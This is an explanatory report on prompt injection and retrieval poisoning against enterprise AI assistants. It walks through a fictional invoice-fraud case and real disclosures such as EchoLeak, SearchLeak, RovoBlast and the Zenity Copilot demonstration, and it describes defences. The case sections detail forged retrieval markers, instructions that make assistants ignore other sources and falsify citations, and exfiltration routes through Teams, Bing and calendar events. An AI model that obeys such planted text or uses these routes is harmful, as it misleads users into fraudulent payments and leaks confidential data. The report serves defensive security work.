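A web survey by Khodayari and colleagues gives a partial picture of how many people are planting instructions on public pages, which laboratory attacks don't show. For their main sample, they searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, for 3,963 known injection phrases. They then checked the 27,860 matches, many of which were harmless text such as tutorials about prompt injection.

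That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages belonging to 285 hosts, or about eight pages for every million addresses in the sample. Across the full set, which includes injections found through internet-scanning services, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from using personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
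| Identify AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Extract hidden instructions or secrets | 13 |

Some injections had more than one purpose, so the counts add up to more than the total. Theft was very rare. Promotion is more relevant to enterprise search because it includes the pages with instructions for models to trust no other source. These injections don't need triggers because the ordinary content on their pages can match a question. If Maya's assistant also searches the web, a supplier's product page containing one could appear in its results.

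The survey covers public pages and known phrases, most of them in English. It can't measure injections in private mailboxes or shared folders, and it could miss injections that a site shows only to particular AI systems. The numbers may also have risen since the survey. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% increase in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026.

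### Keeping planted text out of the results

A company can start by indexing less outside content. The assistant probably doesn't need to search junk mail, unanswered calendar invitations from strangers or the whole web to answer questions about suppliers. But Maya needs invoices, which come from outside, so indexing less can remove some routes for planted text but not the one the fraudster used.

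Putting outside mail in a separate index would let the software search it only when a question requires it, or give it a fixed number of places in the results. Suppose Maya's search returned the three highest-scoring internal records and the two highest-scoring outside emails. With the scores above, she would get the supplier register, the contract message and the payment policy, along with the fraudster's email and the genuine invoice. The fraudster could push out the invoice by sending more emails, but he couldn't displace the policy. Separate indexes wouldn't stop Eve, because her report was an internal file.

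Removing hidden text deals with instructions that a person would never see. About 70% of the injections in the web survey were in parts of a page or its accompanying data that a browser doesn't display, and many of the rest used tricks such as matching the text colour to the background. HTML emails allow some of the same tricks. The software should remove hidden text before it converts a record to plain text, because conversion discards the formatting that shows the text was hidden. That loss fits the survey's finding that models followed injections most often in plain text. Removing hidden text doesn't stop instructions in visible text, and it can delete useful material such as image descriptions.

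Changes to the ranking may also help. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that combining keyword search with embeddings blocked every attack in one family, which used pairs of documents tuned to the embedding model. This may be because an embedding model can rate a string of odd tokens as similar to a question even if they share few words. But an attacker can include the question's words in the planted text. Chang and colleagues didn't test their triggers against combined search or reranking, where another model rescores the first results, and they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack.

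*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes another embedding method, RAGPart, which splits a document into fragments, embeds each one separately and averages different combinations, so that a few poisoned fragments have less influence on the document's score. This takes more storage, since a document split into five fragments and averaged three at a time needs ten embeddings. The method is more promising for a long report with one planted paragraph than for a short email written entirely by the fraudster.

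Chang and colleagues tried three simpler defences. Rewording the user's question reduced retrieval of the planted text by less than 10% on most collections, and the reduction disappeared when the attacker prepared for several wordings. A filter for unnatural text flagged the triggers until the attacker repeated the malicious text, which made it score as more predictable. Randomly masking tokens had little effect, because a trigger could still work with some of its tokens masked.

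### Screening records before the model reads them

Software can also check each record the search finds before it enters the model's context. RoyChowdhury and colleagues recommended such checks in 2024, but warned that even an accurate detector would miss some attacks and block some legitimate requests. *GuardRAG* (2026) proposes a version that needs no extra training or language model calls. General injection detectors can do this job too, but a filter at this stage can also use the user's search query.

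Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, use that information. Their filter gives each candidate page a score for relevance (r), another for signs of search manipulation such as repeated keywords (a), and a third for how likely it is to contain instructions (i). It combines them like this:

risk = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

The constant b and the weights β₁ to β₅ are learned from clean and crafted pages, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The products ar and ir let the same warning signs count differently on a highly relevant page. If the risk exceeds about 0.974, the software quarantines the page, keeping it out of the model's context. The software works down a list of 100 candidates until it has accepted ten.

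The researchers used a separate set of questions to choose the threshold that caught the most crafted pages while quarantining no more than 0.5% of clean results. Without changing it, they then tested 300 new questions against a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. For each question they made four crafted pages: one with keywords stuffed into its title, one that opened with a summary of the topic, one that copied a genuine abstract, and one with search terms in hidden fields.

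| Search method | Crafted page in the top ten, no filter | With filter | Clean results wrongly quarantined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.59% |
| Combined search | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.62% |
| Latent semantic analysis, an older way to match by meaning | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.65% |

The filter cut exposure by 83.2% to 83.7%, with almost no effect on the ranking of clean results. But the last column exceeds the 0.5% limit for every search method, because the researchers had enforced the limit only on the questions they used to choose the threshold, and it didn't hold exactly on new ones. Adding keywords to the ranking isn't enough either, since more than nine in ten crafted pages still reached the top ten in combined search without the filter.

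Pages that opened with a summary of the topic were the hardest to stop, and between 21% and 23% of them still got through. They most resemble the fraudster's email, which starts with Pellwick's supposed change of bank and then addresses the assistant. Instructions phrased as ordinary questions or conversational requests were also hard to stop.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. Their attackers prepared every page in advance and never adapted to the filter, all four kinds of page had appeared during development, and the tests didn't include modern embedding models. A follow-up with two small language models found no confirmed case of a model following an injection, even without the filter, so the researchers couldn't estimate how much harm the filter prevents. They also lack a fair comparison showing that the two products in the formula improve on the three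 basic scores.

The error rate matters more in a large company. If a company screens a million clean records, a filter that wrongly withholds 0.5% of them will hide 5,000 from the assistant, and one that withholds 0.65% will hide 6,500. The rates in *SearchInject* are based on appearances in search results, so a record that answers many questions is counted many times. Suppose the company also has ten planted records and the filter catches eight. At the 0.5% rate, a reviewer would have to check about 625 genuine records in the quarantine for each planted one.

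The filter may also wrongly withhold records that Maya particularly needs. A payment policy consists largely of instructions, so a filter might mistake it for an injection. She could still open the policy herself, but she would have to know it was missing. The application can tell her that it withheld a record and give her the title, without passing the text to the model.

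## How injected text changes the use of search results

Suppose the fraudster's email comes first in Maya's search results and no filter catches it. The model reads it alongside the supplier register, Pellwick's invoice and Dev's message about the contract. The injected text can influence which records the model relies on, whether it searches again and which references it gives. Researchers from Zenity demonstrated this against Microsoft 365 Copilot in August 2024, with an email that changed both the bank details in an answer and the reference beside them.

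### The bank-details demonstration

Bargury's team presented the attack at the Black Hat conference, and MITRE added it to ATLAS the following March as case study AML.CS0026, "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider". The insider in the title is Copilot, which can search whatever the employee using it can search. The attacker is an outsider with no account at the company.

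The researchers had noticed that Copilot indexed every email that arrived in an inbox, even if the recipient never opened it. They also probed Copilot and learned from its replies which markers separated the parts of its input, what its search function was called and how it labelled an email. They then developed the injection by trial and error on a separate instance of Copilot, where the target company couldn't see the failed attempts. They disguised the malicious part of the email they finally sent so that the recipient wouldn't notice it.

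MITRE breaks the attack into techniques, and these are the ones that did the work once the email was on its way:

| Part of the attack | What it did | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| A passage that asked and answered a question about a company's bank details | Matched the employee's likely query and supplied the attacker's account | Retrieval Content Crafting, AML.T0066 |
| The email's place in the index | Kept the passage available for any later search that matched it | RAG Poisoning, AML.T0070 |
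| Markers copied from Copilot's own format | Made the passage look like an extract from a real document | False RAG Entry Injection, AML.T0071 |
| A supposed correction to Copilot's instructions | Introduced the attacker's instructions as if the developer had forgotten them | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect, AML.T0051.001 |
| An instruction about the search function | Told the model to use this email and disregard all other results | AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0053 |
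| An instruction about references | Fixed the reference that appeared beside the answer | Citations, AML.T0067.000 |

The email ended with some social pressure. It thanked the assistant and claimed that the user would find extra sources insulting.

When the user asked for the bank details, Copilot gave the attacker's account. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes the answer as citing a reputable file, although the injection told the model to cite the email. The injection also specified the reference number. Copilot's application turned these numbers into links, and the model never saw where they led. The number in the injection probably belonged to a genuine file among the search results.

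An attack on the answer itself also avoided some of Copilot's defences. Halfway through the talk, the Black Hat slides list attempts to get in from outside and to get data out as failures. Copilot could access the web only through Bing, and it wouldn't display links or images that could carry data out. An attack that puts a false account number in the answer doesn't need to get data out, because the employee sends the money.

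In their slides, the researchers claim full control of Copilot's behaviour whenever the attacker can guess the user's prompt, such as "summarize my email". That is a strong claim for a demonstration, and neither the slides nor MITRE's account reports how many attempts succeeded. The researchers also didn't publish a comparison with parts of the email removed, so it is unclear whether the forged markers were essential or whether the flattery made any difference. MITRE classifies the case as an exercise rather than an incident, and rates all the techniques in the table "Demonstrated", not "Realized". The closest measurement is probably the 16% success rate that Chang and colleagues found for getting a chosen answer from GPT-4o, but they tested a different system with different injections.

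Microsoft responded that it was investigating and "continuously improving our systems to proactively identify and mitigate these types of threats". It also pointed customers to its security products. In the statement, which MITRE reproduces, Microsoft doesn't mention a fix for this attack.

### Records inside records

The search software returns several records to the model, with a label before each one and a marker where its extract begins or ends. Someone who knows this format can write forged markers into the body of an email, so that part of the email looks like a separate record. If the search returned four records, the model may then treat them as five.

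In Maya's case, the fraudster could include a block that looks like an extract from the supplier register and lists the finance team as author, this morning's date and the account ending 7716. MITRE notes that an attacker may be able to control a false entry's title, author and creation date. The forgery can also get past tools that monitor a company's data. Because it isn't a file, nobody can delete it directly, and an administrator who searched for a second supplier register would find only the real one.

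MITRE recommends validating retrieved documents and blocking false entries nested inside them. Software can do part of this automatically, because it has a count of the records the search returned and can remove any text that imitates the markers it uses to separate them. It can also choose new markers for every request, so a fraudster can't know them when writing an email that the search might later retrieve. These measures make an exact forgery much harder, but the fraudster can still write in ordinary prose that what follows is the latest entry in the supplier register, and a model might treat it as one.

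### What an override can change

The Copilot demonstration combined several overrides that could also occur separately. The last column of the table below shows what a tool-call log would contain if the software recorded each function and query but not the returned text.

| Form of override | In Maya's case | Trace in a log of tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a source | The assistant takes the account number from the fraudster's email because the email says to | None |
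| Suppressing sources | The assistant leaves out the supplier register and never mentions the account ending 2093 | None |
| Forging a record | The assistant treats part of the email as a new entry in the supplier register | None |
| Changing the query | Maya asks a follow-up question, and the assistant searches only for Pellwick's "new" account | An unusual query |
| Triggering a further call | The assistant also searches for other suppliers' invoices, which Maya never asked for | An extra call |
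| Altering citations | The answer gives the account ending 7716 with a link to the supplier register | None |

An assistant that prefers one source does less harm than one that suppresses the others, as long as it still reports that the records disagree. Maya would see two account numbers and probably call to check. But injected text that only asks the assistant to prefer a source can also lead it to suppress the others, as happened in the SharePoint test when Eve, the saleswoman, claimed that her report took precedence.

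An injection can't change the search that retrieved it, because the model had already written that query. It can only affect a later search, which may happen within moments if the assistant repeats its search loop, or when Maya asks her next question with the email still in the context.

In an example from Zenity's Black Hat talk, the planted text matched a question about how to open an administration page for Power Platform, Microsoft's set of tools for building business applications. According to the slides, it instructed Copilot to abandon that question, search the web for a site the attacker had chosen, hide the results and display only a fixed phrase inviting the user to open the administration page. A reference followed the phrase, presumably leading to the attacker's site instead of the Microsoft page.

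A further call can involve a different tool. In another ATLAS case, ChatGPT used the WebPilot plugin to read a web page containing an injection, which made it call the travel company Expedia's plugin for no reason related to the user's request. When the extra call collects private records, it is the first step in a data theft.

ATLAS doesn't clearly separate these forms. MITRE classifies Zenity's instruction to disregard other results as AI Agent Tool Invocation, even though following it requires no new tool call. A company that counts incidents by ATLAS number could therefore count the same event under either that heading or indirect prompt injection.

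Four of the six forms leave no trace in a list of tool calls. MITRE recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs as well as its tool use. By comparing the retrieved text with the answer, an investigator could see that the search had returned the register and that the answer had left it out. The drawback is that these logs create a second store of confidential company records, which needs its own access controls.

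### False documents without instructions

The fraudster could send the new account number without any instruction to the assistant. MITRE's definition of retrieval content crafting includes this case, since the crafted text may accompany an injection or stand alone. The text affects the rest of Maya's search results differently depending on whether an injection accompanies it.

If the email is false but contains no override, the model has to weigh conflicting evidence. The email gives the account ending 7716, while the register and the invoice give the one ending 2093. A good assistant would report the conflict and mention that someone checked the older number by phone. It might still choose the wrong account, perhaps because the fraudster's email is more recent, but that would be a factual mistake. An override, like Eve's added sentence, gives the model a reason to ignore the conflict.

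A filter that looks for instructions will miss the plain false email because it contains none, but checking the sender or comparing the email with the supplier register could catch both versions.

Some sentences are both a claim and an instruction. "These details replace all earlier ones" is normal wording for a supplier that really has changed banks. Companies often use similar wording in their own documents, such as when a new payment policy replaces last year's. A filter that blocked such sentences would remove many of the records employees most need, but allowing them would let Eve's sentence through.

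An instruction to replace something is legitimate only if its author has authority over that thing. The finance director can replace the payment policy, and Pellwick can announce a change to its own account, which someone at the furniture maker should then verify. But neither Pellwick nor a person posing as Pellwick can decide that the finance team's register no longer counts. The software can't determine this authority from the wording alone, so it would need a rule about which records an outside email can supersede. For bank details, the rule could be that an outside email can't supersede any record.

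### Companies that tell assistants to trust them

Ordinary businesses have started writing similar instructions. In February 2026, Microsoft reported over 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, written to make AI assistants remember a company favourably. Many were instructions to treat the company as a trusted source, or as an authority to cite in future. Microsoft's researchers found the prompts over 60 days while reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, and named the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

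The prompts were in links behind buttons such as "Summarize with AI". When a reader clicked one, the reader's assistant opened with a prompt already filled in. It contained a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company. All the senders were real businesses, not criminal groups, and one of them sold security products. Some tools for making these buttons are free, including a ready-made code package, and their promoters advertise them as a way to get a website cited in AI answers.

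The text in these links reaches the assistant as though the user had typed it, not as a search result, so a rule that gives tool results less authority than the user offers no protection. The effect can also outlast the conversation. If Maya clicked such a button on a packaging company's blog, her assistant might save the instruction and recommend that company months later when she asks it to compare carton suppliers, even if every record it finds is genuine. Microsoft also warned that an assistant that trusts a website might also trust the comments strangers leave there.

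The findings are good evidence that real companies are willing to write hidden instructions to make assistants prefer them, but much weaker evidence that the instructions work. Microsoft said that effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time, but gave no success rate. In multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. It also didn't say how many links it had reviewed, so the 50 prompts can't be used to estimate how common the practice is.

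### Checking the reference

People who receive a surprising answer can check its source, and according to the Black Hat slides, references make an attack easier to detect. The next slide sarcastically makes the point that people don't always check them. A reassuring reference helps an attacker because it makes people less likely to look further. MITRE lists three ways to manipulate a reference, each of which calls for a different check: giving the wrong reference, inventing one, or correctly citing material that the attacker supplied.

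Application code can prevent invented references by generating every reference from a record identifier. The search software numbers the records, the model puts a number beside each claim, and the code converts that number into a title and link. The code discards any title or link the model has written itself. This also makes forged records less effective. The fraudster's imitation of the supplier register is part of his email and has no number of its own, so a reference to the record containing it links to the email.

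But the model still selects the reference number that goes beside each sentence. Copilot's application seems to have built references from identifiers in roughly this way in 2024, and the demonstration still produced a genuine link beside a false account number.

The software also needs to check that the cited record supports the claim. This is easy for an account number. If the answer cites the supplier register for the account ending in 7716, code can search the register for those digits and withhold the answer if they are missing. That check would probably have stopped the demonstration as Zenity Labs describes it, since a reputable company file is unlikely to have contained the attacker's account.

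Ordinary sentences are harder to check. "Pellwick's contract ends this winter" is a fair summary of "runs to December", although the two share few words. Software generally needs a language model to judge such a match, and that model can make mistakes. If the model reads the whole record, it may also read the injection.

Even a perfect check of this sort passes an answer that cites the fraudster's email, because the email really does contain the account ending 7716. MITRE describes a stricter version, a groundedness check, which compares an answer with trusted source material or an approved knowledge base. For Maya, the company could name the supplier register as the only trusted source for bank details. The checks would then give these results:

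| Answer on Maya's screen | Does the cited record exist? | Does it contain the number? | Does the number match the register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7716, citing an invented bank letter | No | No | No |
| 7716, citing the supplier register | Yes | No | No |
| 7716, citing the fraudster's email | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2093, citing the supplier register | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A genuine new account, citing a real email from Pellwick | Yes | Yes | No |

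The last row is a false alarm in one sense, since Pellwick really has changed banks. But the payment policy requires a phone call in this case, so stopping there is reasonable. The method depends on someone naming a trusted source in advance. A company can do that for account numbers, prices and holiday allowances, but for a question such as why last month's cartons arrived late, the only sources may be a few conflicting emails.

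The July 2026 file of MITRE's catalogue links guardrails, the group of safeguards that includes groundedness checks, to retrieval content crafting, RAG poisoning and false RAG entries. It doesn't link guardrails to citation manipulation, where checking a claim against its source would seem most useful.

None of these checks detects an omission. An assistant could say that Pellwick supplies cartons and has a contract until December, with a correct reference for each statement, but leave out the payment policy because of an instruction in an email. The application can reduce that risk by listing the records that the search returned but the answer didn't use. In the demonstration, such a list would have shown the user any genuine bank details that the search had found but Copilot had ignored. The list wouldn't include the payment policy if the fraudster's email had pushed the policy out of the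 search results.

### Showing the sender and making the call

An assistant can show where its information came from, using details from the mail system instead of the text of the message. Beside the answer, Maya might see the sender's full address, a label saying that the email came from outside the company, and a note that this address had never written to her before. These details would give her a fair chance of noticing an address that only resembles Pellwick's. A display name isn't enough, as Zenity showed with two senders called Kris Smith.

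The display has to include every record the model read. If it includes only the cited one, an attacker who controls the citation also controls which sender the user sees. In the Copilot demonstration, the user would have seen the details of a reputable file, and those accurate details would have made the false answer more convincing.

Origin labels also can't help when the sender's account is genuine but someone else controls it. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) reports a test in which the company's attackers had taken over a chief executive's mailbox. They asked Copilot about recent financial activity and found a $247,500 transfer awaiting final approval. They then had Copilot write to the finance team in the executive's style, asking for a change to the recipient's bank account. The test didn't involve prompt injection, because the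 attackers typed their requests directly to Copilot. Barracuda sells email security, but the problem is real, since the finance team would have seen the right name, the right address and a correct description of a real payment.

Confirming a request through a second channel, such as the phone call in the furniture maker's payment policy, addresses that problem. MITRE similarly recommends calling back on a known number to guard against faked voice and video calls. A call to Pellwick would have exposed the fraudster's email, regardless of how high it ranked or what reference the assistant gave. It would also have exposed a request sent from a hijacked mailbox.

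The second channel has to be separate from both the email account and the assistant. Replying to the email is useless if an attacker controls the account. In Barracuda's test, forwarding rules intercepted the confirmation, according to IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test*. Asking the assistant for Pellwick's phone number has the same weakness, because the fraudster can also put a phone number in his email. Maya should look up the number in the supplier register herself.

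Maya also has to remember to call the supplier, and the policy may not appear in her search results. The company's payment software can enforce the call by blocking payment to any account that differs from the register until a second employee has recorded the call. This works even if the assistant's answer is completely wrong, but it protects only payments. Maya also asks the assistant about delivery dates and contract terms, and she is unlikely to phone a supplier to confirm each one.

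## How a search tool is made to leak data

A data leak can be complete before Maya has finished reading the assistant's answer, whereas a wrong account number on her screen does no damage until she acts on it. Like the bank-details attack, a leak starts with an outsider's text in the assistant's context, but the attacker also needs a way to get the data out of the company.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

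*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an AI assistant: reading private data, reading content an attacker can control, and communicating with the outside world. The attacker needs private data to steal and untrusted content to carry instructions to the assistant. An assistant that has access to both but can't communicate externally may still mislead its user, but the data stays inside the company.

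Enterprise search is designed to give the assistant both private data and untrusted content. To answer Maya's question about Pellwick, the assistant needed the finance team's register and an outsider's invoice in the same context. A company that kept private data and untrusted content apart would lose many of the answers it bought the assistant to provide.

Of the conditions for a leak, the channel for sending data out is usually the easiest to remove. Willison had collected cases of such attacks going back to ChatGPT in April 2023, including one in Slack in August 2024. He wrote that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking that channel.

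An assistant can leak data without sending a message, by including an image in its answer. When a browser loads an image, it sends the image's full web address to a server, which normally records the request. If that address contains an account number, the server's owner can read the number in the log, even if no image exists. A link can carry data in the same way, but someone has to click it.

### EchoLeak, which began with an email

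Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, according to a timeline compiled from public sources in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). The flaw became public on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

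*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' own account of the attack. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary email, which could come from any address. The employee didn't have to open it or click anything. The attack began when the employee asked Copilot a question and the search returned the email, so "zero-click" means that the victim did nothing unusual.

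The attacker couldn't know what the employee would ask, so the researchers wrote a long email in sections, each presented as a guide to a different workplace subject, such as onboarding or leave. They put the attack instructions in every section. Because each section could have its own embedding, a single email could match many questions. Ravia reports that this got the email retrieved for various topics, but gives no retrieval rate.

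The instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and place it in a web address. Copilot had several safeguards against this, and the researchers got past each one.

Microsoft's injection classifier passed the email because its wording addressed a human reader and never mentioned AI. Copilot also removed links and images that pointed outside the company, but its filter didn't recognise a less common way of writing them. The remaining defence was the browser, which enforced a Content Security Policy. This policy lists the places from which a web page may load material, and the attacker's server wasn't on it.

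The browser was allowed to load images from Microsoft Teams, and one Teams service would fetch a web address on request. The browser could therefore ask Teams for the image, and Teams would contact the attacker's server. The researchers had already found a similar route through SharePoint, but unlike the Teams route, it required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

The email also included an instruction not to mention the email, and Copilot left it out of the references, as it had with Eve's false sales report. An employee would have seen at most a broken image.

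EchoLeak could reach anything in the model's context, including the conversation so far, the records Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's and company's names. Suppose Maya had asked about Pellwick and then, in the same conversation, about parental leave. If the second question retrieved an EchoLeak-style email, that email could have leaked Pellwick's real account number, its contract end date and the name of its new contact, Ruth Amsel. A fraudster could use those details to write a much more convincing email. He couldn't have obtained the legal memo, because Maya doesn't have permission to read it.

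GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record in a public vulnerability database, lists EchoLeak's severity as 9.3 out of 10 according to Microsoft and 7.5 according to the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft judged that the attack affected more than the vulnerable component and had a small effect on data integrity, while the national database included neither effect in its score.

Nobody has reported a real theft using EchoLeak. Microsoft told the researchers that the attack had affected no customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded its exploitation as "none" three days after disclosure. Microsoft was in the best position to check its logs, but it also had the most to lose from reporting a theft. The lack of complaints from users is weak evidence because the attack left them little to notice.

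### The dispute over "LLM scope violation"

Ravia proposed a new term, "LLM scope violation", for the central step in EchoLeak. The violation occurs when instructions from an untrusted source make a language model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compared it to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged program to open a file for it, which is close to the confused deputy problem.

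Ravia hopes that a narrower name than "prompt injection" will lead to narrower defences, such as one that looks for outside emails that refer to data inside the company. Similarly, programmers had to distinguish the stack overflow from other buffer overflows, a family of memory errors, before they could build a specific defence against it.

In a post on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison (2025) disagreed that the pattern was new or needed its own term. He traced the flaw to the familiar problem of instructions and data sharing one context. He is probably right about the cause, but a new term can still be useful if software can detect what it describes.

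That is hard because an ordinary business request can also come from outside and refer to inside data. For example, Pellwick might write, "Please confirm which account you have on file for us." This causes harm only if the assistant sends the answer without Maya deciding to, so the definition depends mostly on its words about consent. Software also can't observe which data a model is using, though it can detect that an internal account number is about to go to an address that first appeared in an outside email. A rule against that would be a form of information-flow control. Aim developed a product to detect scope violations, but Ravia gives no test results for it.

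### SearchLeak, which began with a link

A year later, on June 4, Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which covers another Copilot leak, CVE-2026-42824. EchoLeak's catalogue entry has the same title, so the CVE number is the safest way to tell the two apart. A different research group, Varonis Threat Labs, which belongs to a data security company, discovered the newer flaw and named it SearchLeak.

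Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that started with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Like many search pages, Copilot's enterprise search page accepted a query as part of its web address. It passed that text to the model, which treated it as a request and could follow instructions in it. If a signed-in employee clicked the link, Copilot began work without the employee typing anything. Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection, after the parameter, or named field, in the web address that carries the text.

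The link's genuine Microsoft domain also helped the attacker. Anti-phishing tools look for suspicious destinations, and this destination was the company's own assistant.

A SearchLeak link put the attacker's words where the user's question normally goes, as the "Summarize with AI" buttons do. The attacker could also use the link to choose what Copilot searched for, whereas EchoLeak took whatever the employee's work had brought into the context.

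The attacker could reach anything Copilot could search on the victim's behalf, including email, meetings and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. In its published example, Varonis took the subject line of an email. Some services put one-time login codes in subject lines, so an attacker trying to get into an account could request a code and then steal it. Varonis also mentions salary records and acquisition plans as examples of what Copilot might be able to find, but doesn't show anyone extracting them.

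The safeguard on Copilot's output failed because of a timing flaw called a race condition. The page was supposed to turn any web code in the answer into harmless text, but it did so only after the model had finished writing. Copilot displays answers as it writes them, so the browser requested the image and sent the data before the safeguard took effect.

The browser's list of permitted image sources still excluded the attacker's server but included Bing. Bing's search-by-image feature accepts the address of a picture, which Bing's servers then fetch. The browser's policy doesn't apply to requests from those servers. The stolen title was in the address that Bing fetched.

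Ravia had published Copilot's list of permitted image sources in the account of EchoLeak, and the list already included Bing. EchoLeak had shown that a permitted domain can be used to send data out if it fetches addresses on request. A review of the whole list for that behaviour might have found the Bing route a year earlier, though Bing's presence on the list doesn't prove that anyone at Microsoft had noticed this use of its image search.

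Microsoft rated SearchLeak "Critical" on its own severity scale but gave it a numerical score of only 6.5. That score has the same inputs as the national database's 7.5 for EchoLeak, except that SearchLeak requires the user to click a link, so the click accounts for the full one-point difference. The click may matter less in practice than this difference suggests, since employees routinely click links to Microsoft services.

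Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw as not exploited and fully mitigated, with nothing for customers to do. It doesn't specify what Microsoft changed. According to Varonis, the attack needed all three weaknesses, the link field, the late cleaning and the Bing feature, so fixing any one would have stopped this version.

Varonis had reported the same kind of link in the consumer version of Copilot in January 2026, under the name Reprompt. This kind of link also worked in Enterprise Search, where the company's researchers had expected stronger protection.

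### Two flaws in Atlassian's Rovo

The same weakness soon appeared in Rovo, the AI assistant of Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira and the document system Confluence. Rovo can also search connected services such as Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), presented at the DEF CON security conference in August, describes a link that put text in Rovo's chat box and ran it without warning the user or asking for confirmation.

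Rovo included ResearchAgent, a tool that could browse websites over several steps by itself. An attacker's instructions could make Rovo find internal data and then use ResearchAgent to send it out through what looked like ordinary web research. The researchers rarely had to disguise those instructions, and they called Rovo's protection against untrusted prompts "almost non-existent".

To estimate how much data was exposed, the team first asked Rovo what it could read. A model's description of its own access isn't reliable evidence, but demonstrations supported part of Rovo's answer. SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data* reports that the team extracted Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content containing personal data.

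The report to Atlassian is dated November 4, 2025, according to Bugcrowd's record of it, *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)* (2026). Atlassian paid a $6,000 reward in January 2026 and deployed a fix on July 8, eight months after the report. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak.

The July fix may not have affected another Rovo flaw, which the security company PromptArmor found independently. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, an employee uploads a file that contains hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as requested, adds what it finds to an attacker's web address, and opens that address. When the employee comes back to the chat, it shows suggested ticket updates but no trace of the leak.

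The attack worked even when the company's administrator had turned off web search for Rovo. According to PromptArmor, the setting disabled web search but not Rovo's separate tool for opening web pages. An administrator could reasonably have believed that turning off web search would prevent this kind of leak.

PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click. The Hacker News (2026) disputes that label because the victim still has to give Rovo the poisoned file and make a request. It prefers the narrower claim that the leak needs no separate approval. PromptArmor also names support tickets as a possible entry point. An attack through a ticket would be closer to EchoLeak because the employee wouldn't have to upload anything.

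PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on May 23 and published on August 5, after two follow-up messages went unanswered. As of August 8, The Hacker News had found no confirmation of a fix and no reports of real attacks through either Rovo flaw, though it noted that the lack of reports doesn't prove there were no attacks.

In a statement to SecurityWeek, Atlassian compared the problem to phishing and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. That is sensible advice for a file found online, but less helpful for a link to Atlassian's own website, which RovoBlast used, or for a support desk that has to read whatever customers send.

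### Leaks through a calendar and a set of fixed addresses

Data can also leak through a calendar event rather than a web address. In January 2026, the security company Miggo described a flaw in Google's Gemini that an attacker could exploit by putting instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the recipient later asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini created a new event containing a summary of their private meetings. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the new event. Google fixed the flaw.

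OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to the web addresses it opened, but the security company Radware found an attack, ZombieAgent, that got around this restriction. The researchers gave ChatGPT a set of complete addresses, each standing for one character, and ChatGPT leaked the data by opening the addresses in the order that spelled it out. OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025.

| Case | Entry point | What the victim did | Data in reach | How the data left | Fix |
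|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email from outside | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Everything in the context | Image request through a Teams service | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Search field in a link | Clicked the link | Email, meetings and files the victim could open | Image request through Bing | Announced June 2026 |
| RovoBlast, Atlassian Rovo | Chat field in a link | Clicked the link | Atlassian records and connected services | Rovo's own web requests | July 2026 |
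| Document flaw, Atlassian Rovo | Uploaded file | Uploaded the file and asked for help with tickets | Atlassian records and connected services | Rovo's tool for opening web pages | Unconfirmed in August 2026 |
| Calendar flaw, Google Gemini | Calendar invitation | Asked about their schedule | Private meetings | A new calendar event | Announced January 2026 |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | Content in connected services | Asked ChatGPT to work with that content | Connected email and files | The order of requests to fixed addresses | December 2025 |

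In all of these cases, the assistant acted with the victim's permissions. This limits the damage to what one employee can see, but it also makes the attack hard to spot. Varonis points out that in Rovo's case, the activity happens under a legitimate user's identity and looks like normal use of the assistant.

The data also left through ordinary features. Bing fetches pictures for image search, and calendars show events to other people so that colleagues can arrange meetings. These features became ways to leak data once a model that reads strangers' text could choose what to put into them.

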